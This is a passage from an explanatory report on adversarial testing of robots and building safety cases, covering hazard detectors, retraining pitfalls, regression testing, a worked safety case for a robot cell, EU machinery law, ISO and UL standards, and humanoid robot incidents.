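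### The experiment with the can

Dorofeev and colleagues have not tested the game. In an earlier experiment, they tested whether a model could learn to recognize one hazard from simulated pictures. They made five videos of a can on a table in the Webots simulator, with the can a safe distance from the edge in some scenes and too close to it in others. They trained a classifier on frames from the videos and evaluated it frame by frame. Its precision was 0.99 and its recall was 0.69.

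A precision of 0.99 means that 99 of every 100 alarms were correct. Dorofeev and colleagues welcome this because false alarms erode an operator's trust. A recall of 0.69 means that the classifier caught 69 of every 100 unsafe frames and missed the other 31. Misses matter more for this job, because a miss leaves the can where a child can knock it down, while a false alarm makes the robot move it a little further in.

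If the robot checked ten frames of each placement, its errors would probably not be independent, because ten frames of the same can, from the same angle and in the same light, are almost the same picture. A classifier that misses an unsafe placement in one frame will probably miss it in the rest, and in the worst case 31% of unsafe placements would go unnoticed. If the errors were independent, the robot would miss an unsafe placement in all ten frames only about eight times in a million.

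The team concludes that discovering the scenarios is the difficult part, rather than learning a safety policy once they are defined. This result is an odd basis for that claim, since the team itself had defined the scenario and the classifier still missed nearly a third of the unsafe frames. More examples close to the boundary might well help, as the team suggests, but nobody has shown that the game would produce better ones than a simple sweep over distances from the edge.

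### Questioning the robot's model of the world

*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Michigan and NASA, describes a related method that has undergone more testing. It starts from a list of the states and actions a robot can reason about. In each round, a simple chatbot goes through every change of state the list allows, challenges the conditions each action assumes, and asks open questions, such as where to find independent records of failures. ChatGPT suggested additions to the list, and one researcher narrowed them down to between two and five at each stage.

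After five rounds in each of eight settings, from house cleaning to a lunar habitat, the team gave a standard planning program 50 problems per setting, with failures taken from outside documents. The planner solved 350 of the 400 problems, ranging from all 50 for household repairs to 32 for a scenario based on a film about a nuclear missile. A problem counted as solved if the planner found a sequence of actions that would work according to their stated effects. If ChatGPT had added an action called "repair the leak" with the stated effect that the leak is gone, the planner would accept it.

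The team also ran 12 trials with real robots, using models trained on what the exercise had produced. One robot dealt with the hazard correctly in all seven of its trials, for example by aborting its task when a person entered the workspace. The other succeeded in three of its five trials. It failed to detect the hazard in the other two because the lighting had changed the colours its detector relied on. The team ran no such trials with the models from before the questioning, so it is impossible to tell how much the questioning helped the robots.

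### A hazard detector built from injury records

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's planner unchanged and adds a separate detector. The detector receives a picture of the scene and the next planned action, and reports whether the action is risky, what type of injury it could cause and which object creates the hazard. For example, it should flag watering a plant above a power strip, but not moving the power strip out of the way first.

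The team derived seven hazard categories from the World Health Organization's classification of injuries and an American database of hospital injury reports: fire, electricity, falls, cuts, crushing, infection and chemicals. They left out collisions, which they regard as a matter for the motion planner, so the detector would not cover the moving arm in the robot cell. People and a language model then wrote 2,400 scenarios and varied them by adding a second hazard, removing the hazard or choosing a harmless action. Adding generated pictures to these scenarios produced 15,100 training pairs, each consisting of a picture and an action.

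The table gives the accuracy of the larger of two detectors, along with the score of a program that calls every action risky, which follows from the mix of cases in each test:

| Test | Before training | After training | Always answering "risky" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 563 held-out cases with generated pictures | 58.3% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| 329 real photographs | 47.3% | 54.3% | 54.4% |

The detector learned something useful from generated pictures, but on real photographs it did no better than always raising an alarm. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of risky and harmless cases, people scored 85.6% and the detector scored 50.5%, which is about chance.

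Choi and colleagues say their detector has the advantage of raising fewer false alarms than general models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, called 83.3% of the harmless photographs risky. In a household simulation, it flagged 57% of the safe steps, while the detector flagged 38.5%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1, also from 2025, flagged 29% in the same simulation, so the advantage does not hold against every general model.

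In a further test, a planner chose the right countermeasure 90.4% of the time when it received the correct injury type and hazard, and 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. A warning that misidentifies the injury type and hazard may therefore lead to the wrong correction.

| | Dorofeev and colleagues | Sheetz and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the hazards | A list of assets | Questions to a team of people and programs | Injury records |
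| What the method corrects | The safety rules, then the robot's models | The robot's list of states and actions | Nothing in the planner; it adds a detector |
| Does the search react to corrections? | Yes, in the proposed game | Yes, over several rounds | No |
| Tests | One can in simulation, without the game | 400 planning problems and 12 robot trials | Photographs and a simulated household |

### How retraining goes wrong

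**The robot learns to beat one adversary.** *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from one side. The robot learns to lean into the wind. When the wind stops, it keeps leaning and may fall over.

Researchers trained simulated walking robots together with adversaries that disturbed their movements. A robot trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but much worse against adversaries from other training runs. Training with three adversaries removed most of this difference. For a one-legged hopper, the average reward in eight unfamiliar tests with altered friction was 472 without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Two other robots gained much less.

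Similarly, driving policies in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tended to do best on scenarios from the generator used to train them.

**Retraining a robot only on corrections can make it forget what it learned before.** In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) looked for moments when a robot policy was uncertain and collected expert demonstrations of how to recover from them. The policy originally completed 59.8% of its simulated tasks. Retraining on the old and new data together raised this to 72.4%, while retraining on the new data alone cut it to 28.4%. The policy retrained on the new data alone succeeded only 0.4% of the time even on the five tasks that the new demonstrations covered, probably because the recoveries showed so little of each task.

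They also tried to protect the old skills without old data. One method adds the penalty

*λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²*

to the training objective, where *θⱼ* is a parameter of the network, *θ₀ⱼ* its value before retraining, *Fⱼ* a measure of how much it mattered for the old tasks, and *λ* the strength of the penalty. The policy forgot less but also learned less, and reached 61.4%.

*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports an even steeper loss. A policy trained only on new tasks did well on them, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. Also training it on its own recorded runs of the earlier tasks reduced the loss. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports resistance to forgetting when stored old data is replayed during training. Both papers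 support mixing examples of earlier tasks into the new training.

These experiments measure task completion. A network could keep its success rate but no longer slow down near a hand, so the old examples should include safety-critical ones.

**Correcting one case can damage another.** Goel and colleagues retrained a plug-inserting policy on one of the altered plugs that had defeated it. In simulation, success with that plug rose from 25% to 87.8%, but success with the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5%. The failure rate with the original plug therefore tripled, although they describe performance on it as preserved. Retraining on a different altered plug caused no such loss. On a real arm, the first retrained policy's success rate rose from 22.5% to 90% with its altered plug and fell from 90% to 85% with the original. The fall could easily be chance, since each rate comes from only 40 trials.

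**The robot becomes too cautious.** If the adversary can create situations with no safe way out, the policy gets penalised whatever it does and may learn to avoid the task. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains a driving policy only on dangerous scenarios that the car can resolve, and reports better driving than with unrestricted adversarial training. Engineers should still keep the unresolvable scenarios for testing, because a fence or a slower arm might resolve them.

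*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) examines long lists of rules for robots, many of them produced by language models. Some rules repeat or contradict each other. Under one rule, the robot must avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would confine most household robots to one room. A program also applied a rule about fragile items to a banana and ruled out cutting it.

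Conflicts between rules can be hard to see because each rule looks sensible alone. In the kindergarten, the robot might have to keep cans 15 cm from every edge and also avoid holding objects near children. If a child approaches while the robot is holding a can beside a table 25 cm wide, the robot can neither put the can down nor keep holding it. An adversary can look for such cases if it also scores a point whenever the rules leave the robot no permitted action. The engineers then decide which rule takes priority.

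### Regression tests, held-out hazards and fresh adversaries

A regression test checks that a correction has not broken something that used to work. For a learned controller, it should include ordinary tasks and every failure the engineers have already corrected, each with small variations, because a network may pass the exact recorded case and fail a slightly different one.

The test must also be large enough. An engineer needs about 160 runs with each of the old and new policies to have an 80% chance of noticing that failures have risen from 4% to 12.5%, as with the plug.

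Held-out hazards are failures that the engineers never use for training. It is best to hold out whole kinds of failure. If the arm in the cell presses on a hand whenever an unfamiliar tool lies on the bench, the engineers could retrain it with wrenches and hammers and keep clamps and drills for the test. Picking test runs at random would put wrenches in both sets, and the arm could pass by recognising them. The type of image also matters, since Choi and colleagues' results dropped from generated scenes to photographs. Once the team has adjusted the training a few times in response to results on the held-out set, that set is effectively training data, so some cases should stay unused until the final version.

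The old adversary learned the weaknesses of the old robot, so Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, generate new dangerous traffic against the latest version of a driving policy in every round of training. For the final check, an engineer should go further by freezing the robot, training several adversaries from scratch with different random seeds, and including one search method that was not used in the retraining.

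### When to stop

Dorofeev and colleagues list three ways for their game to end: a maximum number of rounds, a time limit, or an adversary that finds no new hazards. The first two only limit the amount of testing, and the third may only mean that the adversary is weak. In one of Sheetz and colleagues' settings, which involved several robots on Mars, the questions began to repeat and planning success levelled off after about six rounds. The repetition shows that the questioner had few new questions left, but undiscovered hazards may remain. Sheetz and colleagues leave the decision about when to stop to the team's discretion.

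It is safer to write the rule down before retraining starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the arm and the hand on the bench, it might require all of the following:

- The retrained arm passes every known critical failure, including the variations.
- Three fresh adversaries find no new critical failure, each with a budget that was enough to find planted flaws.
- The arm passes the held-out hazards.
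- Its success at ordinary work has dropped by no more than two percentage points.
- It completes enough failure-free cycles from the operating distribution to support the failure rate that the engineers intend to claim. The count goes back to zero after every retraining.

The rule should also limit the number of attempts, because a loop of testing and retraining, as in *RL-STPA*, can otherwise go on indefinitely. If the arm still presses on hands after three rounds, the engineers should stop retraining it and fit a force limit that works independently of the network. When the force exceeds that limit, the arm has to back away, because locking the brakes would hold the hand against the bench.

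## Using the results in a safety case

After the final round of testing, the engineers have a hazard list, thousands of simulated runs, a set of failures and a corrected robot. A safety case organizes this material into claims, arguments and evidence for someone who took no part in the work and must judge whether the robot is safe enough to use. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as covering a particular application in a specified environment, so a case for one factory does not automatically hold for another. UL Standards & Engagement is an American standards body, and UL 4600 is its standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision.

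A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm stops before anyone who walks in from the front can touch it". The evidence for it might be a record of 30 measured stops. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this case, the longest stop took 0.49 s, people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, and the monitored floor is long enough that someone walking at that speed can't reach the arm before it stops. Without the argument, an assessor can't tell which later changes, such as a heavier gripper that lengthens the stop, would undermine the claim.

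### A short safety case for the robot cell

Suppose the engineers have put a fence with a maintenance gate along the side of the invented cell and lengthened the monitored floor at the front from 1.0 m to 2.4 m. The new length allows for a walker in dark overalls who leans in with an outstretched arm:

*1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4 m*.

The 1.2 m is DGUV's largest supplement for leaning over a horizontal zone, the 0.3 m covers late detection of the overalls, and the 0.1 m covers measurement error. The arm still runs its fixed program.

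The main claim is that the cell is acceptably safe for trained adults who load castings, at up to 48,000 cycles a year. Six smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard list is adequate for this use. | The team applied STPA to the whole cell and FMEA to the scanner and brake, and an engineer from another site reviewed both. | Hazard list, version 4, including H1 (moving arm with a person in reach), H2 (person pressed against an object) and all assumptions |
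| Nobody can walk into the arm from the side. | The fence blocks the way. It stands 0.5 m beyond the arm's reach, so the arm can't pin anyone against it. | Drawings, and a replay of the 50 earlier side collisions, none of which recurred |
| The arm can't start while someone is behind the gate. | Everyone who enters takes a key from the gate, and the arm has no power until all the keys are back. | Test of the key switch |
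| The arm is at rest when a walker from the front reaches it. | The monitored floor is long enough for the measured stopping time. | 30 stops at full speed, and trials with a dummy |
| The arm does not crush a hand on the bench. | It backs away when the contact force exceeds the limit. | Force-gauge readings at 12 points on the bench |
| The team has looked for failures that the list does not contain. | The search found nearly all the flaws that a colleague had planted. | Search record: three searches of 10,000 runs, with one new failure |

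In the new failure, a worker jogs in from the front at 2.5 m/s, leaning forward with an outstretched arm. Stopping in time would require 1.25 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.55 m of monitored floor, so the worker touches the robot 0.06 s before it stops, or 0.18 s before if wearing dark overalls.

The case therefore has to report a remaining risk. The engineers considered a longer zone, but it would cover a path that people use all day, which would cause constant stops. If the arm runs at 1 m/s and brakes steadily over the last 0.3 s, it hits the jogger at 0.2 m/s, or at 0.6 m/s if the jogger is wearing dark overalls. The engineers ask the factory to issue light-coloured workwear and forbid running. A second remaining risk is that someone follows a colleague through the gate without taking a key. An assessor might well find the first risk unacceptable, since moving the path may cost very little.

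The case does not include a collision rate. Even 300,000 failure-free cycles from the operating distribution would only put the rate below 1 in 100,000 cycles. That limit allows up to 0.48 collisions a year, which is still "probable" in the risk matrix. Lowering it to 0.01 a year, the top of the "remote" class, would take 14.4 million failure-free cycles, or 14,400 hours at the speed of Huck's simulated workstation. The case therefore has to rely mainly on the fence and the stopping distance.

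### Records for the assessor

An assessor can't judge a search from its result alone. The record should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to record | Problem if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | Robot program, scanner settings, simulator, safety rule and hazard list | The results may belong to a program that is no longer installed. |
| Scenario space | Parameter ranges, permitted actions and longest sequence | Nobody can tell a safe situation from an untested one. |
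| Search budget | Runs, random seeds and stopping rule for every search, including abandoned ones | The team could repeat the search until it found nothing. |
| Baselines | Random sampling with the same budget, and planted flaws found and missed | A weak search looks the same as a safe robot. |
| Exclusions | Every discarded failure and forbidden action, with the reason | A real hazard may be among the discarded artefacts. |
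| Simulator validation | Measured and simulated stopping times and forces, and known differences | The simulated arm may brake better than the real one. |

The limit on sequence length is easy to overlook. When Huck extracted dangerous sequences from his simple model, he limited the worker to 12 actions in one simulated workplace and 10 in the other two, so that method could not find a collision that needed more actions. He also used simplified models of the human body, because he was testing a concept. For a real robot cell, the validation has to cover the simulated person as well as the robot, for example by comparing the simulated reach with that of tall workers.

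### How much a search adds to the case

In Huck's gearbox workplace, only the search of the full simulation found that someone could accidentally press the start button with an elbow. Huck attributes this to the search relying on fewer assumptions about possible hazards. A checklist that mentions the start button would probably lead an analyst to think of someone pressing it on purpose. The best argument for putting adversarial results in a safety case is that the search can find hazards an analyst would miss. One such failure is enough to refute a claim, provided it is not an artefact.

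A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because it may have looked in the wrong place. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 20% chance that the corrected cell still has a serious flaw, and the planted flaws suggest that the search finds 90% of the flaws within its scenario space. If every possible flaw lies in that space, an unsuccessful search reduces the 20% to

*0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%*.

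Now suppose that half of the 20% belongs to flaws outside the space, such as those that require an action the simulated worker cannot perform. The result is then

*(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 12%*.

Even a perfect search of the same space would leave 0.1/0.9 = 11%, so more computing time would hardly help. To reduce this figure further, the engineers need a wider scenario space or a different kind of evidence.

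This fits Huck's advice to use his techniques only alongside existing hazard analysis. He thought they were not yet ready for real-world use and were worth the extra work only for complex or highly critical systems. By that standard, the original cell hardly needed a search, since its main flaw could be found with arithmetic. A cell with a learned controller would be a better candidate.

### What the law and the standards require

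As of December 2026, the European Union's Machinery Directive still applies. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

The Regulation requires a risk assessment but not a safety case, and it lets the manufacturer choose the assessment technique. The manufacturer must compile technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years. The documentation must include the protective measures, any remaining risks, and the results of tests to verify that the machine complies. A manufacturer who runs an adversarial search for that purpose should therefore file the failures along with the successes. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and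 how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it.

Further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
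- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need third-party assessment. Two concern self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. In the cell, a network that decides whether a person is present could fall into these categories, but one that only moves the arm would not, as long as the scanner and the force limit protect people independently. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale.

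The rules on artificial intelligence are still changing. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the machinery rules. The Machinery Regulation does not yet have harmonised standards on AI, which are officially recognised by the EU. Manufacturers who follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers not to wait for them, because they must still carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards. It says they should also take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

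Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application or cell. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that the document can't list every significant hazard because the sources are often unique to an application. Part 2 has clauses on risk assessment and on verification and validation, including checks of guards, safety settings and contact limits. Its annex on verification methods is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. No clause is devoted to simulation or adversarial search.

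UL 4600 requires a safety case. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), uses road vehicles as its worked example but allows for other autonomous systems. According to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the standard's lists of things to consider. Vehicle makers can combine UL 4600 with ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, are insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 provide what is missing.

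| Document | Required | Permitted as evidence but not required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse, risk reduction, and documentation of tests and remaining risks | STPA, simulation, adversarial search, a safety case |
| ISO 10218:2025, for anyone claiming conformity | Risk assessment, then verification and validation | Methods from the informative annexes, and simulation to support them |
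| ISO 21448, for vehicle makers claiming conformity | Evaluation of known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Any particular search algorithm |
| UL 4600, for anyone claiming conformity | A safety case with claims, argument and evidence | Adversarial results as part of that evidence |

A search can't replace anything in the middle column. If ISO 10218 calls for a check of the contact force, 10,000 simulated contacts can show where to put the force gauge, but someone still has to measure the force with it.

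### Humanoid robots and the missing standard

Standards lag furthest behind for robots that must keep their balance. A factory arm normally holds its position when an emergency stop cuts the power, but a two-legged robot may fall on whoever is beside it, so the stop command can be an unsafe control action.

BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO is therefore preparing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and the standard should be published around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft, an early version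 that members comment on before a wider vote.

Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China had already made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to exceed 100,000 for the year.

Several robots have already hit or threatened people. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) describes a public show in Xinjiang in June where a robot performing a martial-arts move kicked a small child in the stomach. The child was not seriously hurt. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) covers two later events. In China, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, which shows why the person holding the stop button should stand out of reach. In a Russian electronics shop, a robot made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it, though it may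 have been under remote control.

Even if ISO 25785-1 had been finished, it would not have covered the show or the shop, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. The kick in Xinjiang was also predictable without a sophisticated search. Any hazard analysis of a robot that performs martial arts should list a spectator within reach of its leg as a hazard, and a barrier would have kept the child away. In the EU, exhibitors may demonstrate a machine that does not yet comply with the Regulation, but they must put up a sign saying so and take adequate measures to protect people.

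In mid-2026, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal article in which humanoid makers said they knew of no serious injury or death. The makers address the risk of falling in different ways. Dexmate builds robots with a wheeled base that holds the battery, which keeps the center of gravity low. Agility's robots work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. Neura Robotics has kept the legs on its 80 kg model, and the company's founder says the robot collapses onto itself instead of toppling if it can't recover its balance.

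An assessor can inspect a cage or a wheeled base fairly easily. The controlled collapse is harder to assess because it has to work in every posture and with any joint failure. An adversarial search would help here, because it could vary the posture, floor slope, failed joint and bystander's position to look for a fall that hits the bystander. The engineers could then reproduce the worst cases with a real robot and a dummy.

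Other rules may arrive sooner, but they address different problems. In December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The provisions that Global Times reports cover matters such as emotional dependence, privacy and consent to intimate contact, but not a safe distance from a robot that kicks.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer decides whether the risks need further reduction and then declares on its sole responsibility that the machine complies. The cell's manufacturer is normally the company that combines the arm, scanner and fence into a working machine. A factory that builds the cell for its own use also counts as the manufacturer.

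A third-party assessor can refuse a certificate where the law requires one, and the authorities can demand the documentation, but the manufacturer stays responsible and must also tell the user about the remaining risks. The employer, who has separate duties under workplace law, then decides whether to have people work in the cell.

In the example, the company that built the cell would have to either accept the risk to a jogger who leans in or lengthen the monitored floor. The factory manager could make that easier by moving the path. Before deciding, both should ask the people who load the castings how often anyone runs.
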